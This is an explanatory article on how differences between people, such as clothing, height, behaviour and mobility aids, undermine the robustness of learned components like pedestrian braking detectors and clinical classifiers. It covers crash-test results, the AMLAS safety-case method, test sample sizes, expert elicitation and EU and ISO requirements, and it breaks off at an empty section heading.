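# Human variation and the robustness of machine-learned components that work with people

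## How differences between people affect a learned component

A *learned component* is a part of a larger system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such components now make up much of the software in cars that brake for pedestrians, cameras that watch a driver's face, robots that share a workbench with an assembly worker and systems that advise doctors. People differ in how they look, how they move and how they respond to a machine's warnings or advice, so a component that works well for most people can work badly for some, even if its overall test results are good. Engineers who claim that a system with learned components is safe have to decide which people and which kinds of human behaviour the claim covers.

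Many of these components come from supervised learning, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* as follows. The developer starts with pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as a camera image and y is the right answer for it, and assumes that some unknown function f links the two. Training searches for a function h that approximates f by adjusting the model's parameters to make a *loss*, a number that measures how far h is from the right answers, as small as possible. The function h should also work on inputs that were not in the training data, which is called generalisation. The data set largely takes the place of the written specification that describes what ordinary software must do. As a result, wheelchair users can be missing from the data without any engineer having ruled them out of scope and without any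 document recording the gap.

*Performance* is how well a component does its task on a stated measure, such as the share of correct outputs. *Robustness* is whether that performance holds on inputs that differ from the training data but are still to be expected in use. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, make the same distinction and warn that such measures do not capture risk directly. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is far more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, but each counts as one error. To specify robustness more precisely, they suggest listing the *dimensions of variation*, the features along which people or conditions differ, such as height, clothing or lighting.

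A *human in the loop* is a person whose state, actions or decisions affect what the system does while it runs. The loop was originally a control circuit, in which a sensor feeds a controller that moves an actuator. *Humanwashing* (2026) suggests that one of the earliest examples may be a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, in which a person monitors or reprogrammes such a circuit. It objects that systems which only issue decisions contain no comparable loop. Usage varies. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reserves the phrase for constant physical control and describes a person who can only override the machine as "on" the loop. *Empowering cyberphysical systems of systems with intelligence* (2021) includes both the operator and the person whose posture or biometrics the system passively monitors. This wider sense is the useful one for questions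 of human variation, because a component can fail somebody who never touches a control.

### Appearance: a pedestrian in different clothes

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking uses cameras, often together with radar, to detect a person in the car's path, and brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver does not react in time. The pedestrian does not operate the system and usually cannot tell whether an approaching car has it.

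The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers in the United States fund, tested three such systems against changes of clothing. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) announced the results that January, and Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, described the method. Test drivers approached an adult-sized dummy at 40 km/h (25 mph) in the dark while it crossed the road from one side or the other. The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. Light towers gave the crosswalk no light, 10 lux or 20 lux, the last being the level that the US Federal Highway Administration recommends. The outcome measure was the share of its speed that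 the car shed before impact, so that 100% means no collision. With low-beam headlights the averages were these:

| Car (2023 model) | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
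| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59 and the Subaru Forester in 2% of 53. Reflective strips help drivers recognise a person at night by picking out the movement of the limbs, but they did not help the cameras in the Honda and the Mazda. Neither car slowed at all when the dummy wore them, and the Mazda did worse with the strips than with plain black clothing at every level of lighting.

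Some of the smaller differences are less reliable. Each figure comes from at most six runs, so two complete misses could explain the CR-V's fall from 95% to 62% in white clothing as the light increased. The results for the strips are more reliable because both cars scored zero at all three lighting levels.

The cause of the failure is not settled. Kidd and Spivey suggest that strips on black cloth may have looked like separate segments instead of one human form, and they say either the hardware or the detection algorithms could be at fault. The test measures only how the whole car behaves, so it cannot show how much of the failure lies in a learned detector and how much in the sensors or the braking logic. They also note that testing organizations around the world use dummies built to common requirements, so a manufacturer who designs for those dummies may end up with a system that works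 for little else. In the standard IIHS test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers.

Road workers wear their strips on fluorescent cloth, not on black, so it was unclear whether the finding applied to them. The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (October 2025) tested a full high-visibility outfit of the kind that road crews and emergency workers wear. Four cars each made five valid runs at 40 km/h under each condition, with no street lighting at night. The entries show the number of runs in which the car did not hit the dummy.

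| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

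At night, the cars avoided the dummy in ordinary clothes in 60% of runs. Their 2019 predecessors avoided it in none of sixteen runs, so the technology has clearly improved. But the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any night run with the high-visibility outfit, whereas it responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothes. There were only five runs per condition, and if the outfit made no difference, all three responses would still fall in the ordinary-clothes runs by chance about one time in twelve. Whatever the cause, the result does establish that the Accord has a high miss rate for a worker in that outfit at night.

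### Behaviour, response and change over time

People differ in appearance, including clothing, height, skin tone and, for a camera that watches drivers, the shape of the face and eyes. They also differ in behaviour. For example, one pedestrian may walk straight across the road while another stops halfway or turns back. The two overlap in a camera image because what a person is doing changes their outline. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) therefore compares the miss rates of eight pedestrian detectors by the position of the legs and elbows, the direction the body faces and which joints are hidden.

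People also differ in how they respond once the system acts. In the AAA tests, the protocol required the driver to release the accelerator within half a second of a warning, without braking or steering, so that the cars could be compared fairly. Real drivers vary, and one set of runs suggests that this variation could affect whether a car hits someone. By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Model 3 never applied its emergency brakes. In the three runs without a collision, the car slowed because the driver had released the pedal, which starts regenerative braking in an electric car, and it cleared the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres. A driver slower to release the pedal might have hit the dummy, unless the automatic braking had then activated.

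Any of these differences can be lasting or temporary. *Between-person variation* means lasting differences between people, such as adult height or a permanent limp. *Within-person variation* means changes in the same person over time, through fatigue, learning or habit. The boundary depends on the use. For example, a jacket is a temporary feature of someone who jogs once a week but an effectively permanent feature of a road worker on the night shift.

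### How an average hides a group

Suppose that a component is right 97% of the time for 95% of people and 60% of the time for the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9515,

or 95.2%. That figure is less than two points below what the majority gets, and nobody could guess from it that a twentieth of the population faces four errors in every ten uses. The errors themselves are very unevenly spread. In 10,000 uses there are 485, of which 200 fall on the small group, so 5% of people bear about 41% of them.

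The same arithmetic can mislead a developer who is trying to improve the component. Raising the majority's accuracy by one point, from 97% to 98%, adds 0.95 points to the overall score. The small group's accuracy would have to rise from 60% to 79% to add as much. A team that judges its work by the overall score has no reason to prefer improving the small group's accuracy, and it will work on the majority's instead if that takes less work.

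In the clothing tests, overall figures hid large differences between cars. Across the AAA cars, the night total rose slightly with the high-visibility outfit, from 12 runs in 20 to 13, but the Accord's fell to zero. In the IIHS trials, the three cars slowed by 53% on average, but the individual figures were 22% for the Honda, 41% for the Mazda and 98% for the Subaru. Crash records show the pattern on a larger scale. Kidd and Spivey cite earlier work in which pedestrian braking cut police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% but had no such benefit at night on unlit roads. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness.

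Splitting the results by group helps only with the right measure. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that a clinical classifier had an accuracy of 0.89 in a subgroup of men with a high body-mass index. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it identifies, was 0.10, give or take 0.10, which made it close to useless for the men who were ill. Accuracy was still high because few of these men had the condition (roughly 7 in 100, working back from the published averages), and a classifier that nearly always outputs "no" is then nearly always correct.

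### Why performance falls for some people

The most familiar cause is scarcity in the training data. Training reduces the average loss. If the examples fall into groups, that average is w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …, where each w is a group's share of the examples and each L is the average loss within that group. A group with 5% of the examples has a weight of 0.05, so an adjustment that hurts this group a lot can still lower the total if it helps everybody else a little. A very flexible model may escape the trade-off by fitting every example it has, but it has few examples from the small group to learn from, so it generalises badly to new members of that group. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure as a reason to demand balanced data. Male patients supplied 93.6% of its training data, although hospitals would use it for both sexes. Hawkins and colleagues quote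 no measured difference in performance between men and women.

How well a model performs on a subgroup depends on more than how common the subgroup is. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) looked for unlabelled subgroups inside the categories that medical image models learn. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A model that sorted X-rays of limbs and joints into normal and abnormal scored 0.91 overall. It scored 0.98 on images with metal hardware in the body, which made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, because metal is easy to see. It scored only 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal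 cases. The signs of this disease are subtle, and only about 60% of its cases were identified in the training labels.

It is hard to tell why pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four data sets and found significantly higher miss rates for children in 30 of the 32 combinations, with an average difference of 20.14%. Children may be scarce in the training images, but they are also smaller and so cover fewer pixels. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* therefore examines the height of the figure in the image to see whether a disparity remains after accounting for size. The evidence on skin tone is mixed. The same eight detectors had comparable miss rates on average for light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians, though that average could hide a gap in one of them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* cites earlier work that found more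 misses on darker skin.

A model can also learn to rely on a cue that holds only for most people, because training rewards whatever predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to what the label describes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a clear example, a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, a tube that shows up clearly on the image, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain, 0.77 on those without and 0.87 overall. It therefore did worst on untreated patients, for whom the condition is most dangerous and a detector would be most useful. If the conjecture about reflective strips is right, the Honda and the Mazda similarly relied on an unbroken human outline, which is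 a sound cue for nearly every pedestrian but a bad one for somebody with bright bands at the knees and elbows.

Those two mechanisms operate before anyone uses the system. Another begins once people know it is there. Developers train and test a component on recordings of how people behave without it, or with an earlier version. Once the component is in service, people learn what it does and adjust. A driver who trusts the automatic brakes may look at the road less, and a pedestrian who has learned that cars stop may step out into a smaller gap. The inputs, or the human actions the designers relied on, then drift away from the test conditions even though the software has not changed. Hawkins and colleagues name one such reaction, *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement, and ask engineers to allow for it wherever a person is supposed to catch the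 component's errors. People adjust in different ways and to different degrees, so a population that looked fairly uniform in the test can vary more in use.

The last mechanism is that some errors recur for the same person. Random errors average out over many uses, since everybody gets a few and a second attempt usually succeeds, but errors caused by a lasting feature of the person do not. Let B be the variance in performance between people and W the random variance between uses by the same person. The average over n uses by one person then has variance B + W/n across people, which approaches B as n grows. The 60% group in the calculation above could be one in which everybody meets an error four times in ten, or one in which four people in ten meet an error every time. Three failures in a row would happen to 6.4% of the group in the first case and 40% in the second. A designer who assumed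 that the overall error rate of 4.85% applied independently to every use would expect three failures in a row for about one person in 9,000. Letting the system take a second look is a common remedy for random errors, but it does little for a road worker whom the system misses because of their outfit.

Differences between people also affect testing. The average score from a test with m people and n recordings of each has a variance of B/m + W/(mn), where B is the variance between people and W is the variance between recordings of the same person. Extra recordings of the same people reduce only the second term. If B and W are equal, a test with a hundred images of each of ten people gives an estimate with about fifty times the variance of a test with one image of each of a thousand people, although both use a thousand images.

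## How a safety argument states which people it covers

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. If the system works with people, they are part of that context, and the developer describes them with a *specified range* for each dimension of variation. This is the range of values over which the developer claims that the component works. A pedestrian detector, for example, might have a specified range of 90 cm to 2 m for height. The claim would not cover a toddler who is 80 cm tall, so the developer would have to explain what protects that child instead.

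AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Engineers at the University of York issued it as guidance in 2021, and Paterson and colleagues described it again in their 2025 paper. Its six stages cover the argument's scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At every stage the team records what it decided and why, and these records become evidence in a ready-made argument pattern. AMLAS starts from the hazards of the whole system. Safety engineers have to identify those separately, and any hazard they miss can be left out of the argument.

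### One requirement from hazard to test

Paterson and colleagues work through a camera system that looks for stop signs. The hazard is a car that misses a sign, enters a junction at speed and hits somebody. The team first decides how many missed signs it can accept per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that figure by the number of stop signs that the car meets in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera records many frames of each sign, so the team also works out in how many of them the detector has to find it. The car's top speed and its braking distance on a bad road determine how far away this has to happen. In the example the reasoning produces three requirements:

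- The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- In each frame, the probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none is below 1%, because a car that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision.
- It places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins and colleagues warn that human performance at a task such as referring patients with eye disease can vary too much to supply a single benchmark. They describe a comparison between eight specialists and a model that makes these referrals. The model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one of the specialists did so 20 times.

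The next stage turns the requirements into measures that a developer can calculate. An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds. Its *mean average precision* is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many of the real objects it finds, how many of its detections are real and how closely its boxes match the true ones. The performance requirement in the example is a score of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The robustness requirement is that the detector maintains this score as six features of the road vary. Rain, fog and the angle of glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three.

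A score contains no metres, so the team has to show that it still captures the original requirements. Any detector that misplaces signs by more than 1.2 metres should fall below 0.90. (Paterson and colleagues word this check the other way round, so that a match too poor for the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. On its own, that version could let through a detector with a good score and badly placed signs.)

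Both the score and the 95% are averages, which causes more trouble with people than with signs. A car at 40 km/h covers 80 metres in about seven seconds, during which a camera recording 30 frames a second takes more than 200 pictures. A pedestrian detector would meet a 95% requirement if it missed everybody in ten scattered frames, which would probably do no harm. It would also meet the requirement if it missed the same 5% of pedestrians in every frame. To rule that out, the requirement has to count people, for example by demanding that for at least 99% of pedestrians in the specified range, the detector finds that person in 95% of the frames.

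### Writing people into the requirement

AMLAS covers variation between people under its robustness requirement. Paterson and colleagues list "the variation of humans in the loop" as a dimension, alongside sensor noise and features of the environment, and leave domain experts to set a range that covers the situations likely to arise in use. For this dimension they cite the Safe-SCAD project, which concerns drivers' attentiveness in partly automated cars. Their own example involves a stop sign and has no human dimension, because the sign's appearance does not depend on who is driving. The 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues is a little more concrete. It mentions differences between patients of different ethnicity, and one of its sample requirements is that a detector identifies a person in any pose.

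The following table is an illustration and does not come from AMLAS or any standard. It takes the format Paterson and colleagues use to list weather and light, and applies it to a pedestrian detector.

| Feature (illustration) | Variability |
|---|---|
| Body : Height | {under 110 cm, 110–140 cm, 140–170 cm, over 170 cm} |
| Body : Mobility aid | {none, stick, walking frame, wheelchair} |
| Clothing : Outer layer | {dark, light, dark with reflective strips, full high-visibility} |
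| Behaviour : Pace | {standing, slow walk, brisk walk, run} |
| Behaviour : Path | {straight across, diagonal, stops halfway, turns back} |

Even this short table contains decisions that somebody has to defend. "Under 110 cm" has no lower end, so it is unclear whether the claim covers a crawling child. "Wheelchair" puts a low sports chair and a powered chair with a headrest into one class, although their outlines have little in common. Mobility aids can't be ordered the way rain can, from none to heavy, so nobody can test the extremes of that row and assume that the middle is safe. The table also leaves out how people respond to the car and how their response changes as they get used to it, which a developer can only find out by watching the same people over time.

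The data requirements follow from the range. AMLAS sorts them into relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For the stop signs, the images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs that exist on UK roads. Each box must contain the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. The data set needs equal numbers of each sign in the highway code and samples of every viable combination of the six features.

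The example data have several shortcomings, and the remedies would be riskier with data about people. The images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have. Filtering could not add people whom a foreign data set lacks. Warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife are scarce, so the team merges them into one class to balance the numbers. If a team merged sticks, walking frames and wheelchairs into "mobility aid" for the same reason, good results on sticks could hide poor results on wheelchairs. Images with heavy rain are also scarce, so the team adds synthetic ones. Generating images of wheelchair users crossing a road would require a model of how they look and move. If the developer's idea of that is wrong, the training data and the test data can share the mistake.

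A separate team verifies the model using images that the developers have never seen. According to Hawkins and colleagues, this secrecy matters because developers who know which images caused a failure can train a model that handles those images but still fails on others of the same kind. The verification team tries to make the model fail by testing at the ends of each range and adding combinations that experts know to be hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. It also increases simulated fog step by step until the score drops below 0.90, then compares that fog level with the worst fog it expects on the road.

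Testing at the ends of a range works if performance declines steadily towards them. Performance may decline that way in fog, but it did not with clothing in the IIHS tests. On a scale from dark to light, black and white clothes are the two ends, and reflective strips on black lie between them. A tester who had tried the Mazda only with black and white clothes would have missed its failure with the strips.

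The last step is to assemble the argument. AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that divides claims into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. It also has boxes for context, assumptions and justifications. For the pedestrian detector, the main claim would be that it meets its requirements for every group in the specified range. The table of human dimensions would be part of the context, and the experts' reasons for choosing it would be a justification. The evidence would be test results for each level of each row in the table. A reviewer can then see whether the safety case covers wheelchair users, and can dispute the reason given.

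### Too many combinations

Completeness is the first requirement to become impractical. The six features in the stop-sign example give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. A pedestrian detector with six environmental features of the same size and the five human features in the table above would have 4⁵ = 1,024 times as many, or 1,769,472. With one image per combination and one minute to label each image, the labelling alone would take one person about sixteen years of full-time work. One image is also little evidence about a combination, because it shows only one person.

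Hawkins and colleagues get 16,856 combinations from only 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obscuration. They accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and ask the team to identify the gaps and argue that they do not matter. Similarly, a draft standard for statistical tests of neural networks, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), would require developers to test each expected disturbance separately where possible, and then to test "meaningful combinations", but developers have to decide which combinations are meaningful.

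*Pairwise testing* is a partial remedy. The tester chooses a small set of tests in which every level of each feature occurs at least once with every level of every other feature. Five features with four levels each form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 160 to cover. Each test covers ten, so 16 well-chosen tests are enough, whereas testing every combination of all five features would take 1,024. All eleven features need only a few dozen tests. If the detector fails whenever a person wears reflective strips, or whenever a short person runs, at least one of these tests will include that condition.

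Pairwise tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. The 16 tests contain 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three levels, so if a failure affects only small children in dark clothes who turn back, there is a one in four chance that the tests include that combination. The hard case that Paterson and colleagues suggest for verification also combines three conditions (fog, obscuration and low light). Experts can add such cases by hand if they think of them. Pairwise testing also comes from ordinary software, where the same input normally gives the same result, whereas a test with one person who uses a walking frame may give a different result from a test with another.

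Using several ranges gives the tester many combinations to cover, and it can also exclude many people even when each range looks generous by itself. Suppose each of five ranges includes 90% of people and the five dimensions are independent. The share of people inside all five is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. Most of the other 41% are ordinary people who are unusual in one respect. To include 90% of people on all five dimensions, each range would have to include about 98%. Real dimensions are seldom independent. Old age, for example, tends to bring both a slower pace and a walking frame. If the same people fell outside every range, the share inside all five would be 90%, and if nobody fell outside more than one, it would be 50%. A developer can find the actual share only by measuring all five dimensions on the same people.

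### How many people to test

Because some errors recur for the same person, the sample size for a claim about people is the number of people, not the number of images or hours of recording. If the component fails for a share p of people, the probability that a random sample of n people includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test on such a sample finds no failures, the largest p compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05. This is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large samples.

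| People tested, with no failures | Largest share who could fail (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer who tests a component on 300 people and sees no failures can claim that it fails for no more than about 1% of the population. If the developer instead tests it on 300 recordings of just ten people, and failures depend on a person's lasting features, the limit is 26%. One failure among the 300 people raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%, and the developer would need to test roughly 475 people in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%.

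Several recordings of each person are still necessary to show whether the component works for that person. If it errs in 40% of a person's uses, a single trial will show no error 60% of the time, but five trials will show no error only 8% of the time, provided the errors are independent.

The limit applies to the population from which the tester drew the sample at random. A test on 300 volunteers from the company's offices does not establish it, since they probably include few children and few people over eighty. The limit also does not apply separately to each group within the population. A group that makes up 5% of people will contribute about 15 to a random sample of 300, and 15 results without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 18% in that group. To show that the group's rate is no higher than 1%, the tester needs 300 people from it, either recruited deliberately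 or included in a random sample of about 6,000. A test programme therefore needs a random sample to estimate how many people the component fails, and a deliberate search for unusual people to find out which people it fails. Pooling the two sets of results without weighting would not estimate the failure rate in any real population.

The mix of people matters even if everyone stays inside the specified range. ISO/IEC's draft gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but later used by a population that is 80% men. Suppose such a system recognises 96% of men's words and 90% of women's. Its average is 93% for an equal mix, but 91.2% if 80% of users are instead women, although nobody's speech has changed. A safety case that quotes an average should state the mix behind it as well as the limits of the range.

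### Who sets the range

A *domain expert* is someone who knows the people and the work involved, such as a human-factors specialist, a clinician or an experienced operator. For a pedestrian detector, useful experts might include a crash investigator, a road crew supervisor and someone who teaches blind people to cross roads. Wheelchair users may know things about crossing a road that these professionals haven't noticed. In some fields, a testing body has already identified some of the people to cover. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, lists the kinds of driver that cameras monitoring drivers' attention should be able to handle.

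The experts cannot do this alone, because they rarely know how a learned component fails. Paterson and colleagues describe an AMLAS project on the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Defining the scope and safety requirements was difficult. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the system's output could lead to them.

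AMLAS relies on discussions with experts but does not specify how to run them. Statisticians and risk analysts have developed methods for this, called *expert elicitation*. A facilitator usually questions each expert alone first, so that the most senior person does not set everybody's answer. The facilitator asks for quantities that somebody could check, such as the walking speed that only one pedestrian in twenty falls below. "What is a normal range?" is a poor question, because one expert may give a range that covers half of all people and another a range that covers nearly all of them. The experts then compare their answers and reasons and may revise them. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the group works towards one probability distribution that a neutral observer could accept after hearing the discussion. In the Delphi method, the experts revise their answers over several anonymous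 rounds. Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows.

How a group combines its judgements can make a large difference. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a model that reads images of the retina, in which three specialists supplied the correct answers by majority vote. When the same specialists settled their disagreements by adjudication instead, the model made 30% fewer errors. The study concerned labels for images, but a vote on the limits of a range could lose information in the same way if two experts who have not worked with stroke patients outvote the one who has.

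Experts tend to err in predictable directions. Their ranges are often too narrow for the confidence they express. If ranges meant to include 90% of people really include 80%, the share of people who fall inside all of five independent ranges drops from 59% to 33%. The people experts know are also a selected group. A hospital doctor sees patients who reach the hospital, and a supervisor knows the workers who stayed in the job. Experts find it easier to name a single unusual feature than a combination of three. And they know how people behave with today's equipment, which is weak evidence of how people will behave once they are used to the new system.

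Some of these errors are easy to detect. If an expert's range is supposed to include 90% of people, the team can measure 100 randomly chosen people and count how many fall outside it. If the expert is right, about ten should, and there is only a 4% chance that 16 or more will. AMLAS also provides for domain experts to review the requirements, and for a simulation that tests whether the whole system is safe when a component meets them exactly. The simulation can expose a badly chosen threshold, but it will not reveal a type of person whom nobody included in it.

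Some hazards are discovered only once a system is in use. Paterson and colleagues report that an AMLAS project on a system for diagnosing prostate cancer had to reopen its hazard analysis after deployment. The system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the tissue on the map it produced. A pathologist who relied on the map might then underestimate the extent of the disease, whereas one who examined the whole slide would not. The design team had not listed this hazard, and a test that counted only correct diagnoses would have missed it.

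### What law and standards require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act obliges some developers to consider differences between people. It governs the data for *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in areas such as employment and education, as well as AI safety components in certain products. According to *Article 10 data and data governance*, the data sets must have appropriate statistical properties, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the provider intends to use the system. They must also take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of that use, as far as the system's purpose requires. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an official page with the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, repeats this list in its summary. The Act does not define a behavioural setting, but on a natural reading the term would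 include whether pedestrians in a city tend to wait for the signal.

Article 13 covers the instructions that a provider gives to the organisation using the system. In the original 2024 text, these must state, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific persons or groups. A buyer could learn from them that a component works less well for some of its staff or customers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. The means of achieving this can include backup and fail-safe plans. None of the three articles specifies how many people to test, what level of confidence to reach or which human dimensions to consider, so a provider has to choose these and defend the choice.

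These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Under the new timetable, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under Annex I, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

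CADE names machinery among the products with the 2028 date. But the same regulation moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, because applying both the AI Act and the machinery law might have produced overlaps. The AI Act mostly applies to Section B products through the law of their sector, so a manufacturer of factory robots should look to the machinery rules for its duties. EU rules for approving cars were in Section B from the start. Articles 10, 13 and 15 therefore do not directly bind the maker of a pedestrian braking system, although the Commission must take their requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

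Carmakers have two more specific documents. ISO 21448 deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which means avoiding harm from a system that works as designed but handles a situation badly. For example, a car may fail to react to a worker in high-visibility clothing even though no part of it has broken. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. It divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous, and the aim is to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Scenarios involving kinds of people or behaviour that nobody has yet identified are among the unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, and the evidence for a safety argument. Paterson and colleagues count it among the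 industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

### The objection that nobody can list the right dimensions

All of this assumes that experts can name the dimensions that matter. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) doubt this in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*. They argue that robots of a given type are much alike but there is no typical human, and that even finding the parameters that capture how people vary is "a seemingly impossible task". People also grow less cautious as a machine becomes familiar, tire over a day, and may improve or decline in ability over months. Two people may adapt to the same robot in different ways, so a model of how people adapt would have to vary from person to person.

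Collecting more data only partly answers the objection. More recordings would help a developer who knows that height matters and has too few children in the data set. They would help much less if nobody had thought to record whether a pedestrian was pushing a pram. The sampling calculation offers some protection because it doesn't require a list of the ways people vary. If 300 randomly chosen people use a component without a failure, the limit of about 1% holds whatever the causes of failure. But it holds only for the population sampled and for behaviour at the time of the test, and the component could still fail everyone in a group that makes up less than 1% of that population.

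Kress-Gazit and colleagues propose making guarantees conditional. For example, an engineer might prove that a robot arm will stop before contact as long as the worker's hand moves no faster than a stated speed. Writing down the condition shows the limit of the guarantee, so designers can decide what the robot should do when somebody exceeds the stated speed. This answers the charge of false certainty well, but a worker whose hand moves faster still has no guarantee, so the developer should also find out how many people break the condition and how often. The same rule of 300 people applies to that question.

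The second part of their answer is to monitor the system while it runs. A *runtime monitor* is software that continually checks whether the stated conditions still hold and triggers a shutdown or a safe mode if they do not. Some monitors may need only a simple model of people. For example, Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention driver-assistance systems that suggest a break when a driver stares or stops moving their eyes, which they regard as universal signs of sleepiness. People may differ in these signs too, and a developer can test whether they do.

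Monitoring performance is harder than monitoring conditions. AMLAS calls for a continuous comparison between the component's performance and its safety requirements, but a detector that misses a pedestrian doesn't record the miss, so the system needs some other indication. If a person first appears in the detector's output at 15 metres on an open road, they were almost certainly visible at 40, and the car can store the images as a probable failure. Engineers can collect such cases and look for what the people have in common, without knowing in advance why the detector missed them. ISO/IEC's draft describes this as a bottom-up approach, from failures in the field to categories that nobody had identified. This is the best reply to the objection because it can discover a missing dimension, but the people in question meet the faulty system first. Practical advice is also incomplete. The University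 of York's *3.1.6 Identifying machine learning deviations*, an undated entry in its online guidance, gives an objective for finding the ways a learned component can depart from its required behaviour, but has only "To be determined" under "Practical guidance".

The remaining element is the *fallback*, the system's response when the person or the component is outside the specified range. A robot can slow down or stop, and a diagnostic system can withhold its advice. A fallback helps only if something triggers it. A fallback triggered by uncertain pedestrian detections might never have started in the Honda Accord that failed to respond to high-visibility clothing at night. Driving more slowly on unlit roads would protect a worker in such clothing without any detection, but it would also slow every journey.

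Many systems hand control to a human operator, which ISO/IEC's draft accepts as a way to achieve robustness. The draft notes that the assessment may then focus on whether the system detects the conditions for a handover. But the operator also has to be ready to take over. One driver may take the wheel at once, while another needs several seconds to understand what is happening. A fallback that depends on a person therefore needs its own specified range.

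## Drivers asked to take back control from an automated car

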